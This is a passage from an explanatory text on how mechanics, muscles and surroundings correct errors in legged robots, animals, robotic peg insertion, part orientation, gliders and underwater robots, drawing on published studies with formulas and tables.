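The walkers that recovered fastest from small errors were not necessarily the best at withstanding pushes. In one series of designs, larger feet made small errors fade more slowly but helped the walker survive a push. McGeer concluded that a designer might accept a slightly unstable gait, and correct it with weak active control, to get a machine that is harder to knock down.

Uneven ground disturbs a walker at every step. Benallegue, Laumond and Berthoz (2020), in *On the mechanical contribution of head stabilization to passive dynamics*, simulated an 80-kilogram walker with light motors at the hips and a controller that kept its trunk upright. On flat ground, they found no limit to how long it could walk. When the slope varied randomly from step to step with a standard deviation of 0.01 radians, about half a degree, it fell after 23 steps on average. A second version, with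 neck joints that held the head level, averaged several million steps on the same ground. Both versions had stable gaits on flat ground, so testing them only there would not have shown the difference. The improvement came from active control of the neck, and was simulated for only one set of body measurements.

### Running on springs

A runner's leg works more like a pogo stick than a stiff pendulum. In *Intelligence by mechanics*, Blickhan, Seyfarth and colleagues (2007) describe the standard model, a point mass on a massless spring, which reproduces the forces between a runner's foot and the ground rather well. They say such springy legs have "self-stability", their term for passive stability.

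An ideal spring returns all the energy it stores, so this model has no impact loss to regulate it. At the top of each hop its energy is

$$E = mgy + \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

where $y$ is the height of the mass and $v$ its forward speed. While $E$ stays constant, the height determines the speed, and a single number describes each hop. The step-to-step map then gives the height of the next hop from the height of the last. If the spring's stiffness, the running speed and the angle at which the leg lands suit one another, this map has a multiplier smaller than 1, and errors in height shrink as the runner exchanges height for speed. An error in $E$ itself does not shrink. A push from behind that adds energy leaves the ideal runner with that energy for good, much as the cart in the first section keeps its error in position. Real legs lose energy and have to replace it, so their total energy can settle,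 but the springs alone don't ensure that.

The model becomes more tolerant if the leg swings backwards just before it lands. If the runner meets a step up, the foot lands early, while the leg still points well forward. Landing with the leg further forward brakes the runner more and throws it higher, as the raised ground requires. If the ground drops away, the leg has longer to swing back and lands more steeply, so the next hop is lower. The runner doesn't have to measure the ground, because the time of landing adjusts the leg's angle. It does need a timer or a signal to start the backward swing at the right moment, and a leg that swings back too fast overcorrects. In animals, muscles and tendons also provide immediate resistance.

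### Hip motors that follow a clock

Fumiya Iida and colleagues built a hopping robot with one leg, a motor at the hip and a springy, unpowered knee. Iida explains in *Biologically Inspired Motor Control for Underactuated Robots* that the hip motor swings the thigh back and forth in a sine wave. If the lower leg is badly placed in the air, the knee spring corrects it when the foot lands. The robot settles into a regular hop after a few steps. Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2012), in *The Implications of Embodiment for Behavior and Cognition*, reproduce a simulation of a hopper of this kind, in which the robot meets a step in the ground and recovers its rhythm with no change in its commands.

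The robot uses feedback at the hip, where a position loop measures the joint angle and drives the motor to keep that angle on the sine wave. Nothing measures the body's height, lean or speed. In the first section's terms, the hopper is open-loop stable, with a low-level motor loop inside the plant.

The robot's stability keeps it hopping but does not determine which way it travels. It hopped steadily forwards when its hip oscillated 2.78 times a second, and backwards at 2.72 times a second. If the other settings were the same, a lasting error of 2% in the commanded frequency would have been enough to make it hop steadily in the wrong direction.

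A gait's stability also depends on the surroundings. Iida's *Cheap Design Approach to Adaptive Behavior* describes a simulated four-legged runner with springy legs. When ground friction increased, the range of stable hip commands narrowed, and some commands that had produced regular running no longer did. The paper also describes a two-legged robot that walked with its hip motors following a fixed sine wave. Because a support bar kept this robot from rolling, pitching or turning, the experiment shows that springs can coordinate knees and ankles but provides little evidence about balance.

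RHex is the most capable machine of this type. Several North American universities developed it from 1998, with funding from the American military research agency DARPA. It has six springy legs with one motor each. In its basic gait, the legs turn in two groups of three, slowly while they bear weight and quickly while they return through the air. As in Iida's hopper, a position loop at each hip keeps the leg on schedule, and the basic controller takes no account of the body's tilt or the terrain. Versions of RHex have run at more than five body lengths a second and climbed stairs. Hoffmann and Pfeifer cite it as evidence that a machine can run over rough ground with simple commands if its mechanics stabilise it.

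RHex has three feet on the ground at a time and a low body, so it can stand without balancing, whereas a two-legged walker tends to topple like an upright pendulum. Its success is good evidence that springy legs help a machine keep its gait, but it doesn't show that a tall biped could manage with equally little sensing.

### Three powered walkers

A purely passive walker needs a slope. Collins, Wisse and Ruina (2001) built one with two legs, knees and swinging arms that walked down a 3.1-degree ramp at about half a metre per second. *Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) presented three robots that could walk on level ground, using small motors or air muscles in place of the slope.

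The Cornell University robot pushed off with its ankle, using a spring that a motor wound between steps. Switches under the other foot triggered the spring's release as that foot was about to land. The Delft robot had air-powered hip muscles, which a foot switch turned on and off once per step. Its ankles were tilted like the axles of a skateboard, so when it leaned sideways, it steered in that direction. The MIT robot, by contrast, measured its tilt, turning speed and joint angles, and a learned controller commanded its ankles 200 times a second.

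Engineers compare machines of different sizes by their cost of transport, which is the energy a machine uses divided by its weight times the distance it travels. The energy counted can be the total or only the mechanical work of the motors or muscles. *Supporting Online Material for Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers* (2005) and an earlier draft, *Powered bipedal robots based on unpowered walking toys* (2004), give the figures behind the comparison with people and with Asimo, the humanoid Honda was then developing.

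| Walker | Total cost of transport | Mechanical cost of transport |
|---|---|---|
| Cornell | 0.2 | 0.055 |
| Delft | 5.3 | 0.08 |
| MIT | 10.5 | not given |
| Person | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Asimo | 3.2 | about 1.6 |

The Cornell robot used about as much energy for its weight as a person does, and about a sixteenth as much as Asimo. Delft's total consists mostly of losses from storing gas at high pressure, and MIT's total reflects a powerful computer carried on a light, slow body. The Asimo figures are estimates from its weight, speed and battery, and the mechanical one includes a guess that half the energy reached the joints. Honda also designed Asimo for stability and smooth motion, and it could climb stairs, while the Cornell robot could only walk forward.

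The Delft robot's foot switches supplied about six bits of information a second, close to the minimum of 4.5 that a controller needs to balance a one-metre rod. But the switches detected when a foot landed, not how far the body leaned, so the robot's mechanics had to provide the rest of its stability.

These robots were not robust. At its best, the Cornell robot walked successfully on about 30% of attempts. Most failures came from a poor launch, and uneven ground also made it fall. Once under way, it usually walked until it reached a wall or the edge of its table. An experienced person could launch the Delft robot successfully most of the time, and uneven floors only occasionally made it fall.

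The MIT robot recovered best, in as little as one step after most disturbances. Its learned controller also made its gait more stable, as measured by its multipliers, than any controller the builders had designed by hand. Both results came from sensing and feedback, but the body made learning easier. With its ankles locked, the robot could already walk down a ramp, and it learned to walk on level ground in minutes without simulation. According to the 2004 draft, most failed attempts ended with the robot standing still instead of crashing.

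A machine with a stable gait can still fall over when it stops walking. Coleman and Ruina (1997), in *An Uncontrolled Toy That Can Walk But Cannot Stand Still*, built a toy that stayed up only while it walked.

### Ruina's change of mind

Andy Ruina of Cornell worked on the toy, the passive walker of 2001 and the powered robots. For years he thought designers should start with a body that walks by itself and then add a little control, as the Wright brothers mastered gliding before they added an engine. In 2018 he withdrew this advice because the approach had not led to robust walking robots, as he explains in *Passive dynamics is not a good basis for robot design and control*.

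He also rejected the evolutionary argument for it, that animals first evolved bodies that moved well and then learned to control them. Our ancestors already had elaborate control systems when they were fish and even worms. But if control is what matters, why do walkers without any control look so human?

Ruina argues that good control looks passive. In his view, a good walker is highly controlled, with a controller optimised mainly to avoid falls and secondarily to use the motors as little as possible. The controller lets gravity and momentum move the legs when they are already going the right way, and stays ready to intervene. An observer who sees little effort wrongly concludes that there is little control.

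The argument from results is strong but not conclusive. Few people built passive-based walkers, and they had little money. The Cornell robot was a single attempt on a budget of 10,000 dollars, so its broken cables and failed launches don't show what the approach could achieve with Honda's resources. The low energy use was real, and the MIT robot did learn easily. But the thin basin of attraction follows from the upright pendulum, not from a lack of money, and McGeer expected that stronger pushes and sideways balance would need active control. Blickhan and colleagues, and Iida, all favour using the body's mechanics but concede that it has tended to limit robots to a few patterns of movement.

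Humanoids of 2025 and 2026 fit Ruina's advice better than his earlier view. Those in the first section rely on fast learned controllers to stay upright. They carry things, handle objects while walking and load dishwashers, which no passive-based walker attempted. Engineers who train walking policies by trial and error also commonly reward staying upright and penalise motor effort, which is close to the optimisation Ruina describes.

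This supports his view of how to build a capable robot. It doesn't show that the body's own dynamics are useless to such a robot, because these machines differ from the 2005 walkers in motors, sensors, computers and budget as well as design philosophy. A fair test would train the same kind of controller on a body that can walk passively and one that can't, then compare how large a push each survives and how much energy each uses. The MIT robot suggests that the controller would at least learn faster on the passive body, but that robot was small and had few joints. Whether such a body performs part of the controller's computation is a separate dispute.

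Ruina's explanation also matters for predicting what a robot will do when its controller goes wrong. A relaxed, energy-efficient gait may come from a body that corrects small errors by itself, or from a controller that corrects them so early that the motors do little work. The two can look the same until the controller fails. To tell them apart, an engineer would have to send the motors a fixed, repeating pattern of commands, push the robot and see whether it returns to its gait.

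## What do animals' bodies correct before their nerves respond?

Biologists can't easily make a running animal's nerves repeat a fixed pattern, so they usually rely on timing to work out what its body corrects by itself. If an animal starts to recover from a push before any nerve signal could have changed its muscles, its mechanics must have started the recovery. The strength of this argument depends on how long the nerves take to respond.

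### Six delays in one reflex

A mammal's fastest nervous response to an unexpected push is the stretch reflex, the one a doctor triggers by tapping below the knee. When a muscle lengthens, sensors in it send a signal to the spinal cord. There the signal crosses a single junction between nerve cells (a synapse) before returning to the same muscle. More and Donelan (2018), in *Scaling of sensorimotor delays in terrestrial mammals*, combined their own measurements with earlier ones to estimate how long each part of the reflex takes. For an animal of mass $M$ in kilograms, the total delay from the stretch to the muscle's peak force is about $31\,M^{0.21}$ milliseconds.

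| | Shrew, 5 g | Elephant, 5,000 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing the stretch | 0.6 ms | 0.6 ms |
| Travel along the nerves, both ways | 1 ms | 70 ms |
| Synapse in the spinal cord | 0.7 ms | 0.7 ms |
| Junction between nerve and muscle | 0.9 ms | 0.9 ms |
| Activation of the muscle | 1 ms | 25 ms |
| Build-up to peak force | 6 ms | 95 ms |
| Whole delay | 10 ms | 180 ms |
| Share of the foot's time on the ground | 25% | 60% |
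| Share of the whole stride | 10% | 25% |

(The totals come from a fitted curve, so the elephant's column doesn't quite add up. The shares are for the speed at which a trot turns into a gallop.)

Nerve signals travel at nearly the same speed in all these animals, so longer legs mean longer delays. But about 70% of the delay arises in the muscle. Large animals' strides also last longer, so although the elephant's delay is about 18 times the shrew's, it takes up only two and a half times as much of the stride. *Sensorimotor responsiveness and resolution* found that giraffes' delays broadly follow the trend for other mammals, with no special adaptation to offset their long legs.

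The delay is a bigger problem at a full sprint, when it takes up almost half of the time a shrew's foot is on the ground and nearly all of that time for an animal of about 200 kilograms, such as a large deer. If the deer steps into a hole at that speed, its foot leaves the ground before the reflex reaches full force. The deer then has to correct the error with its other legs or rely on the mechanics of its body.

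These delays are approximate. More and Donelan had few data for the sensors and junctions, and they are least confident in their figures for the build-up of force. A muscle that is already active or being stretched may produce useful force well before its peak. The true delay could therefore be shorter, which would weaken any argument that a recovery came too early for a reflex. On the other hand, the animal still has to move its limb after the muscle produces force, and *Scaling of inertial delays in terrestrial mammals* counts a response as complete only when that movement ends.

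### What feedback can do in the time

*Effects of sensorimotor delays and muscle force capacity limits* (Mohamed Thangal, More and colleagues, 2026) puts these delays into simple models of animals weighing from one gram to ten tonnes. In one task, a foreleg catches on something at the start of its swing and has to move 30 degrees forward. In the other, a standing animal has to come to rest upright again after a push.

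The models used the same kind of spring-and-damper feedback as the joint loops in the first section, but the information was one reflex delay old. Strong corrections based on old information make a limb oscillate, so the controller has to correct gently. The fastest response without overshoot took six to eight times as long as the delay, and in most cases it used only a fraction of the muscles' force, so stronger muscles would not have made it faster.

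By the study's fitted formulas, a one-kilogram animal needs 199 milliseconds to reposition its leg, but at top speed the leg's swing lasts only 148 milliseconds. A shrew needs 65 milliseconds and has 60, while an elephant needs about 1.2 seconds and has 0.63. In the standing task, feedback also took longer than the fall at every size.

An animal can respond much faster if it prepares the command in advance. In the model, after one delay, the animal pushes with full force in one direction and then brakes with full force in the other, without checking the result. The one-kilogram animal repositions its leg in 62 milliseconds this way. This is a best case, because it assumes the animal knows exactly how long to push.

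Mohamed Thangal and colleagues did not model preflexes or the natural damping and stiffness of limbs. Their result therefore shows that simple feedback is too slow for sudden, large disturbances, but not that mechanics compensates for the delay. Prediction could also compensate, since a nervous system can use old information to estimate what the body is doing now. The researchers cite experiments in which people on a robotic balance simulator learned to stay upright with an extra delay of 400 milliseconds.

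### How an active muscle resists a push

A preflex is the immediate mechanical response of muscle and tendon to a perturbation, before any nerve signal. It occurs because a muscle's force depends on its length and speed as well as the command it receives. Over much of its working range, an active muscle pulls harder when it is longer. It also pulls harder while being stretched and less hard while shortening. The effect of length resembles a spring and that of speed resembles drag, both of which the cart in the first section needed to return to its place.

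Most joints have muscles on both sides. Suppose that a push turns a joint by a small angle $\theta$, and that each muscle acts on the joint with a lever arm $r$. The muscle on one side stretches by $r\theta$ and pulls harder, while its partner shortens by the same amount and pulls less hard. In the simplest model, a muscle's force is proportional to its activity $a$, which runs from 0 when it is relaxed to 1 at full effort. If the two muscles are alike and equally active, the push changes the torque on the joint by

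$$Q = -2\,a\,r^2\,(k\theta + c\dot\theta)$$

where $k$ and $c$ are the amounts by which a fully active muscle's force rises with each unit of stretch and of stretching speed. The minus sign means that the torque opposes the push. It does so at once, because the push itself changes the muscles' length and speed.

The factor $a$ means that doubling the activity doubles the resistance. In a relaxed muscle, only the passive tissue resists. Before the push, the two muscles' torques cancel, so an animal can stiffen a joint without moving it, although both muscles use energy. Beyond a certain length, however, a muscle weakens as it stretches, so $k$ becomes negative and the spring-like part of the torque adds to the push.

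A preflex is therefore not strictly passive, because active muscle needs energy and a continuing nerve signal. In the first section's terms, it gives a powered plant open-loop stability. It also depends on the controller whose errors it limits. If an animal's nervous system misjudges the ground and leaves its muscles slack at landing, its preflexes are weak when it needs them. Similarly, if a robot's policy sets the stiffness of its joints, a wrong command could remove this protection by setting the stiffness to zero.

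### Muscle fibres in a simulated landing

Muscle experiments often stretch fibres smoothly at full activity, unlike what happens when a foot hits the ground. Araz, Weidner and colleagues (2023), in *Muscle preflex response to perturbations in locomotion*, tried to reproduce a landing more closely. They simulated a person hopping on one leg, on level ground or with an unexpected step of five centimetres up or down, and calculated how the knee muscle would lengthen after touchdown. They applied these length changes to nine fibres from a leg muscle of one rat. A motor set the length of each one-millimetre piece of fibre and a sensor measured its force, while a solution held its activity at about 5, 15 or 25% of the maximum.

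Araz and colleagues studied the first 30 milliseconds after touchdown, before a reflex could change the muscle's activity. At first the fibres' stiffness was about the same in every step. Their force then varied with the speed of the stretch, as drag does. The researchers separated this effect from the effect of length by repeating the movements very slowly. Both stiffness and damping depended on how active the fibres were, which supports the role of $a$ in the equation above.

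The fibres did different amounts of work after different steps, mainly because the leg's motion stretched them by different amounts and less because of the effect of speed on force. So a muscle's preflex depends on the leg around it, which determines how far a given landing stretches the muscle.

The landing movements in the test came from a simulation that used a standard mathematical model of muscle. That model failed to predict the fibres' forces, so a leg with real muscle might have moved differently. The motor also imposed the movement regardless of the force the fibre produced. The experiment therefore shows that muscle can produce a suitable force in time, but not that this force would restore a hop.

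### A cannon on a cockroach

Biologists at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whole animals by mounting a small cannon on the backs of running cockroaches. Each cockroach weighed about 2.7 grams and the apparatus about 1.3 grams. A spark lit a few milligrams of black powder, which fired a steel ball to the right, and the recoil pushed the cockroach to the left in less than ten milliseconds. The recoil equalled about 85% of the insect's forward momentum. It raised the insect's sideways speed by about 21 centimetres per second, almost ten times the highest sideways speed in normal running.

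On average, the sideways speed began to fall 13 milliseconds after the push began and was back in its normal range after 27. Each step lasted about 50 milliseconds, so some of the cockroaches recovered without taking another step. This happened in five of the seven trials where the push came in the first half of a step, but in none of the four where it came later. Turning took longer to settle, about 37 milliseconds, and rolling took about 100 in the three trials where it settled at all. On smooth surfaces the cockroaches could not recover within a step, so the legs' resistance worked only when the feet had a good grip.

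The researchers compared the 13 milliseconds with the time a reflex would need. In cockroaches, a nerve signal takes at least 6.5 milliseconds to reach a muscle, and the muscle takes almost 10 more to start producing force. Together these delays exceed 13 milliseconds, even without the time needed to sense the push. But the margin is small. The nerve figure comes from a different species, the onset of recovery varied by about five milliseconds either way, and the fastest complete reflex anyone had measured in a cockroach took 14 milliseconds.

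The way the cockroaches recovered was further evidence. A spring and a damper acting together accounted for about three-quarters of the sideways acceleration. If an animal of mass $m$ sways at its natural frequency, half a sway per step of duration $T$, its sideways stiffness should be

$$K = m\left(\frac{\pi}{T}\right)^2$$

For four grams and 50 milliseconds this gives 16 newtons per metre, and the pushed cockroaches averaged 15. The match suggests that the spring-like behaviour that carries a cockroach through a normal step also stops a sideways push. However, the standard deviation of the stiffness between trials was more than 80% of the average, so the match could be partly luck.

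Only 11 of the 237 trials met the conditions for analysis. One condition was that the insect did not touch the wall of the track, and this rule may have excluded some of the worst recoveries. The researchers also did not record the muscles' electrical activity, the most direct sign of a reflex.

A later experiment, described in Georgia Tech's *How roaches run on rough terrian* (2015), did record muscle activity. When cockroaches of the same species ran over obstacles up to three times their hip height, the researchers detected no change in the activity of key control muscles. The activity did change with larger obstacles. This is consistent with mechanics handling moderate disturbances and the nerves helping with large ones, although the experiment could have missed a small change in activity or a change in another muscle.

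### Guinea fowl without a reflex

Guinea fowl run on two legs, so they can't shift their weight to several other feet when one lands badly. In *Tuning of feedforward control enables stable muscle force-length dynamics*, Gordon, Holt and colleagues (2020) review earlier experiments in which running birds met an unexpected drop in the ground. A large calf muscle, the lateral gastrocnemius, quickly absorbed energy and helped stabilise the birds without a reflex response. This is some of the clearest evidence for a preflex, because an animal can't prepare for a drop it doesn't expect.

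Guinea fowl use several overlapping mechanisms when they run over obstacles. They adjust their muscles in advance, the muscles resist mechanically on contact, and a reflex adds force after about 40 milliseconds. The signal takes 6 of those milliseconds, and the muscle takes the other 34 to respond.

Gordon and colleagues tried to remove the stretch reflex that starts in a bird's calf muscle. They cut the nerve to the muscle in both legs and repaired it immediately. Over several weeks the nerve grew back, and the birds regained control of the muscle but not the reflex. The birds then ran on a treadmill, on the level and over obstacles, while sensors measured the muscle's length, force and electrical activity.

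| Calf muscle | Intact birds | Birds without the reflex |
|---|---|---|
| Extra work on an obstacle, per kg of muscle | 3.60 J | 3.88 J |
| Time active, share of the stride | 29% | 37% |
| Start of activity | normal | 23 ms earlier |

Without the reflex, the muscle did nearly the same work, but the birds had changed how they ran. They activated the muscle earlier and kept it active for longer, even on level ground. On obstacles, they relied on a much larger rise in peak force to do the same work. They had probably adjusted their planned commands during the weeks of recovery.

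In both groups, the muscle's activity began to rise 30 to 40 milliseconds before the obstacle changed the muscle's length or force, so part of the response was anticipation. Intact birds then showed a second burst of activity, which Gordon and colleagues attribute to the reflex. In the birds that had the operation, this part of the stride varied greatly between individuals. The reflex therefore contributes in a healthy bird, even though a bird can learn to run without it. The operation also left other senses intact, and reflexes from neighbouring muscles may have survived, so these birds were not running on mechanics alone.

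### Dividing the credit

Early recovery is good evidence that mechanics has begun to act, but it doesn't show how much of the whole recovery is mechanical. An experiment could separate the mechanical and neural contributions by their timing. Hidden drops keep the animal from preparing for a particular disturbance, and electrical recordings show when the muscle's activity changes. Mohamed Thangal and colleagues also suggest cooling the nerves to slow their signals, if experimenters can do so without cooling the muscles. This would delay the parts of the recovery that depend on the nerves, so any part that kept its timing would point to mechanics.

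Even this could not divide the force neatly. In the simple model, a muscle's force is $F = a\,g$, where $g$ depends on its length and speed. If a disturbance changes $g$ by $\Delta g$ and the nerves change the activity by $\Delta a$, the force changes by

$$\Delta F = a\,\Delta g + g\,\Delta a + \Delta a\,\Delta g$$

The first term is the preflex at the muscle's existing level of activity, the second is the nerves' contribution, and the third depends on both. For example, if a stretch alone would raise the force by half, and extra activity alone would also raise it by half, together they raise it by 125%. The 25 percentage points beyond their sum can't be attributed to either one alone. The first term also contains $a$, which the nervous system set before the disturbance. *Mechanical control* (Reynaga and Azizi, 2026) accordingly describes mechanical and neural control as parallel pathways,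 and adds that mechanics contributes even to slow movements, when the nerves have plenty of time to respond.

How much the body corrects on its own may also depend on its size. The experiments on running animals used cockroaches and guinea fowl. Small animals' limbs have so much damping for their weight that they tend to stop without overshooting, while large animals' limbs have relatively less and are more likely to swing past their target. Mohamed Thangal and colleagues suggest that large animals may therefore depend more on feedback and use prediction to make up for its delay. If so, a body the size of a person's corrects less on its own than a cockroach's does.

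## How do surroundings correct a machine's errors?

The cockroaches that recovered from a cannon's recoil within a step needed ground their feet could grip, because their legs had to push against it to correct the error. Walls, slopes, air and water can also correct errors. Engineers have studied this most closely in a common factory job, putting a peg into a hole.

### A peg, a bevel and a flexible wrist

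A robot arm is too slow to steer a slightly misplaced peg into a hole at working speed. In the MIT lecture *Rigid Part Mating*, Whitney (2004) considers an arm moving at 25 centimetres per second with a peg 1.3 millimetres off centre. To follow the edge of the hole, the arm would need to make sideways corrections at up to 50 Hz, which no arm with a practical reach can do. Whitney advises expecting such errors and arranging for the peg to go in anyway.

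A hole that a robot must fit a peg into usually has a chamfer, which is a bevelled rim. A peg that lands on the bevel slides inwards if the bevel is steep enough to overcome friction. The width of the bevel is in effect a basin of attraction. A peg that lands beyond it meets a flat surface that doesn't push it towards the hole.

The peg must also be free to move sideways, because a stiff wrist resists the bevel's push. A wrist that is merely soft lets the peg move, but the bevel pushes on the peg's tip, far below the wrist, so the peg tilts as well as shifts. A tilted peg can catch on both sides of the hole.

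A device called the remote centre compliance (RCC) solves this with springy links. Every such mounting has a compliance centre, a point where a force shifts the part without turning it and a torque turns it without shifting it. The RCC sits at the wrist, but its links place this point near the peg's tip. The bevel therefore shifts the peg without tilting it, and the walls of the hole then turn it straight. With the compliance centre at the tip, Whitney measured almost no resistance once the peg had crossed the bevel. The Charles Stark Draper Laboratory in Massachusetts invented the RCC in the mid-1970s, and factories were using versions of it extensively by 1982 (Hennessey, *Compliant Part Mating and Minimum Energy Chamfer Design*).

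### Wedging and jamming

A peg can still get stuck while it touches the hole at two points, one at its tip and one at the hole's mouth. It wedges if the contact forces squeeze it so that no push will move it, and a hard enough push may damage the parts. Whitney gives the condition under which this can happen as

$$\theta > \frac{c}{\mu}$$

where $\theta$ is the peg's tilt in radians when the second contact begins, $\mu$ the coefficient of friction, and $c$ the gap between the two diameters divided by the hole's diameter. For a 20-millimetre hole with a gap of 0.02 millimetres and a friction coefficient of 0.2, the limit is about 0.3 degrees.

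A jammed peg is stuck because the push on it points the wrong way, so a different push can free it. Let $F_z$ be the force along the hole, $F_x$ the sideways force and $M$ the torque, all measured at the peg's tip, and let $r$ be the peg's radius and $l$ its depth in the hole. The balance of forces shows that a peg with two contacts keeps moving if

$$\left|\frac{M}{rF_z} + \mu(1+\lambda)\frac{F_x}{F_z}\right| < \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \frac{l}{2r\mu}$$

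and $|F_x/F_z|$ is also below $1/\mu$. If there is no sideways force, the line of the push may miss the centre of the tip by up to $l/2\mu$. With a friction coefficient of 0.2, that is 5 millimetres when the peg is 2 millimetres deep and 25 millimetres when it is 10 millimetres deep. Jamming is therefore most likely near the mouth of the hole. The RCC helps because it keeps both $F_x$ and $M$ small.

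These formulas treat the peg as two-dimensional. Lan, Castellani and colleagues (2023) showed in *On the correctness of using two-dimensional representations* that this simplification can lead to wrong predictions of jamming, because a real peg seldom tilts in the same direction as it is displaced. The RCC also depends on how the robot holds the peg. Li points out in *Integration of Active Control and Passive Compliance for Peg-And-Hole Assembly* that if the gripper picks up the peg at an angle, the compliance centre is no longer in the right place relative to the peg.

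### Learned insertion with soft wrists

Newer wrists are much softer. *Four-Axis Adaptive Fingers Hand for Object Insertion* (2024) reports that RCC-type wrists tolerate a misalignment of about 2 millimetres, while softer wrists have inserted round pegs that were misaligned by 10 or 11 millimetres, and square and triangular pegs misaligned by 4 millimetres.

Fuchioka, Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Object Insertion with a Soft Wrist through Sim-to-Real Privileged Training*, combined a soft wrist with a learned policy. They trained the policy only in simulation and only with a round peg. Twenty times a second, it used the arm's position and the forces at the wrist to choose a shift of up to 3 millimetres in each direction. It never commanded a rotation, because the wrist's three springs let contact with the hole turn the peg.

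The researchers then tried it on a real arm, which started up to 10 millimetres from its usual position. They tested two trained versions, the best and the middling performer in simulation. Each entry gives the number of successes out of 20.

| Tilt of the peg in the gripper | Round peg, best / middling | Square peg, best / middling |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 20 / 20 | 14 / 9 |
| +5° | 19 / 16 | 9 / 2 |
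| −5° | 16 / 18 | 11 / 17 |

The middling policy inserted the square peg 17 times when the tilt was in one direction and twice when it was in the other. The researchers attributed its success to a learned movement that happened to suit the first direction. So the wrist helped to straighten the peg, but the result still depended heavily on how the policy moved it.

A common failure was that the peg missed the hole and never reached it. The wrist can't correct this, since a flat surface doesn't guide the peg sideways. The policy had to search for the hole by dragging the peg lightly, because pressing down too early let friction pin the peg in place. The fit was also loose, with a 42-millimetre hole for a 40-millimetre peg. By Whitney's formula, a peg tilted by 5 degrees would wedge there only if the friction coefficient exceeded about 0.55. The experiment is good evidence that a soft wrist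 simplifies the policy's task, but weaker evidence that it does so for close-fitting parts.

### Orienting parts without looking at them

Walls can gather parts that start almost anywhere, whereas a hole corrects a peg that is already nearly in place. In the 1980s Michael Erdmann and Matthew Mason showed that a robot could orient a part by tilting a tray in a planned sequence, without sensing the part's position. The part slides once the tangent of the tilt angle exceeds the coefficient of friction, then comes to rest against a wall or in a corner. Each tilt reduces the number of possible positions until only one remains.

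Ken Goldberg did the same with a gripper that has two parallel jaws. Imagine a rectangular block of length $a$ and width $b$, lying between slippery jaws. If its long sides make an angle $\theta$ with the direction in which the jaws close, the gap it needs is

$$w(\theta) = a|\cos\theta| + b|\sin\theta|$$

As the jaws close, the block turns whichever way makes this gap smaller. The gap is widest where $\tan\theta = b/a$, or about 27 degrees for a block twice as long as it is wide. If the block starts at a smaller angle, it turns until the jaws hold it by its ends, and if it starts at a larger one, it turns until they hold its long sides.

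One squeeze therefore reduces all the possible starting angles to two. The gripper now opens, turns by 45 degrees and squeezes again. Whichever way the block was lying, its long sides are now 45 degrees from the closing direction, so the second squeeze brings the jaws against them. This lines up the block but doesn't determine which end is which. In 1993 Goldberg published a proof that some sequence of squeezes will orient any part with straight sides, apart from such ambiguities due to symmetry.

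The plan also tolerates errors by the controller. Any turn between about 27 and 63 degrees would still line up the block with the jaws, so the command could be wrong by up to 18 degrees.

Friction reduces this tolerance because rough jaws can hold the block by two opposite corners and stop it turning. After an exact 45-degree turn, this happens once the coefficient of friction exceeds one third. In the first squeeze, even a little friction makes the block stick at some starting angles. A jaw that can slide freely sideways largely avoids the problem because it can't resist the block's rotation.

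Later planners allowed for friction. Zumel (1997) oriented parts between two flat palms using plans that needed the part's shape and centre of mass but only an upper limit on friction. *A Sensorless Insertion Strategy for Rigid Planar Parts* (Balkcom, Trinkle and Gottlieb, 2002) plans pushes that guarantee a part seats correctly in a fixture, by excluding every push that could produce an unwanted kind of contact. Such guarantees hold only for the part and the friction assumed in the plan.

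### Soft hands on tables and edges

A table can correct an error in the height of a robot's hand. If the camera's estimate of the table's height is too low, the policy may command the hand to a point one centimetre below the surface. The table stops the hand at the right height, but the hand then presses on it with a force that depends on the robot's stiffness. A soft hand with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre presses with 2 newtons. A stiff arm and hand at 20,000 newtons per metre press with 200 newtons, which is enough to break things.

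Clemens Eppner, Raphael Deimel and Oliver Brock of the Technical University of Berlin built grasping strategies that use tables, walls and edges to help correct a robot hand's errors. They call these surfaces "environmental constraints" and found that people also use them when picking things up. A soft hand can slide its fingers along a table until they slip under an object, or push a flat object over the edge and grip the part that sticks out. While the hand stays in contact with a surface, the robot has to position it accurately only in the directions that the surface leaves free. *Towards Generalized Robot Assembly* (2023) applies the same reasoning to assembly, where each new contact limits how the part can move and so reduces the uncertainty about where it is.

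The object a robot grips can correct some of the controller's errors. Hoffmann and Pfeifer describe a hand with elastic tendons and soft fingertips. The controller sends the same "close" command for every object, and the fingers settle into a different grip on each. They also describe a gripper made from a bag of ground coffee. The robot presses the bag onto an object, the grains flow around it, and a pump removes the air, which stiffens the bag. Neither design needs to sense the object's shape, but the controller still has to bring the hand or gripper to the object.

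### Air

Air can hold a glider at a steady angle if the glider is balanced the opposite way from the X-29, with its centre of gravity a distance $s$ ahead of the neutral point, the place where extra lift acts. If a disturbance raises the nose and adds lift $\Delta L$, the extra lift produces a torque

$$\Delta M = -s\,\Delta L$$

where the minus sign means that it turns the nose back down. Take a one-kilogram glider whose lift rises by a third, or 3.3 newtons. With $s$ at one centimetre, the torque is 0.033 newton-metres nose-down. If someone moves the battery so that the centre of gravity lies one centimetre behind the neutral point, the glider becomes unstable. Engineers call the restoring tendency static stability. Like the cart on a spring, the glider also needs damping to settle.

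The air corrects the glider's angle to the airflow but not its path over the ground. A steady sidewind of 5 metres per second soon carries it sideways at that speed, however stable it is.

Flapping wings also slow down unwanted turns. When an animal turns, one wing moves through the air faster than usual and the other more slowly. If the flapping speed is $w$ and the turn adds or subtracts $v$, and drag grows with the square of speed, the difference in drag is

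$$k(w+v)^2 - k(w-v)^2 = 4kwv$$

with $k$ a constant for the wing. This difference opposes the turn on both the forward and the backward stroke. It is proportional to $v$, so the turn dies away exponentially, and faster flapping makes it die away sooner. Tyson Hedrick, Bo Cheng and Xinyan Deng described the effect in 2009 and found that it applies to animals from fruit flies to large birds. Like the drag on the cart, it damps the motion without restoring the old heading.

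### Water

A submerged robot stays upright if its centre of buoyancy, where the water's upward push acts, is above its centre of gravity. For a neutrally buoyant robot of weight $W$, with a distance $h$ between the two centres, a tilt of $\theta$ produces a restoring torque of $Wh\sin\theta$, as in a hanging pendulum. If the controller keeps sending a wrong command to a thruster, the robot's resting angle only shifts, unless the thruster's torque exceeds $Wh$. For a 50-kilogram robot with $h$ at 2 centimetres, that limit is 9.8 newton-metres.

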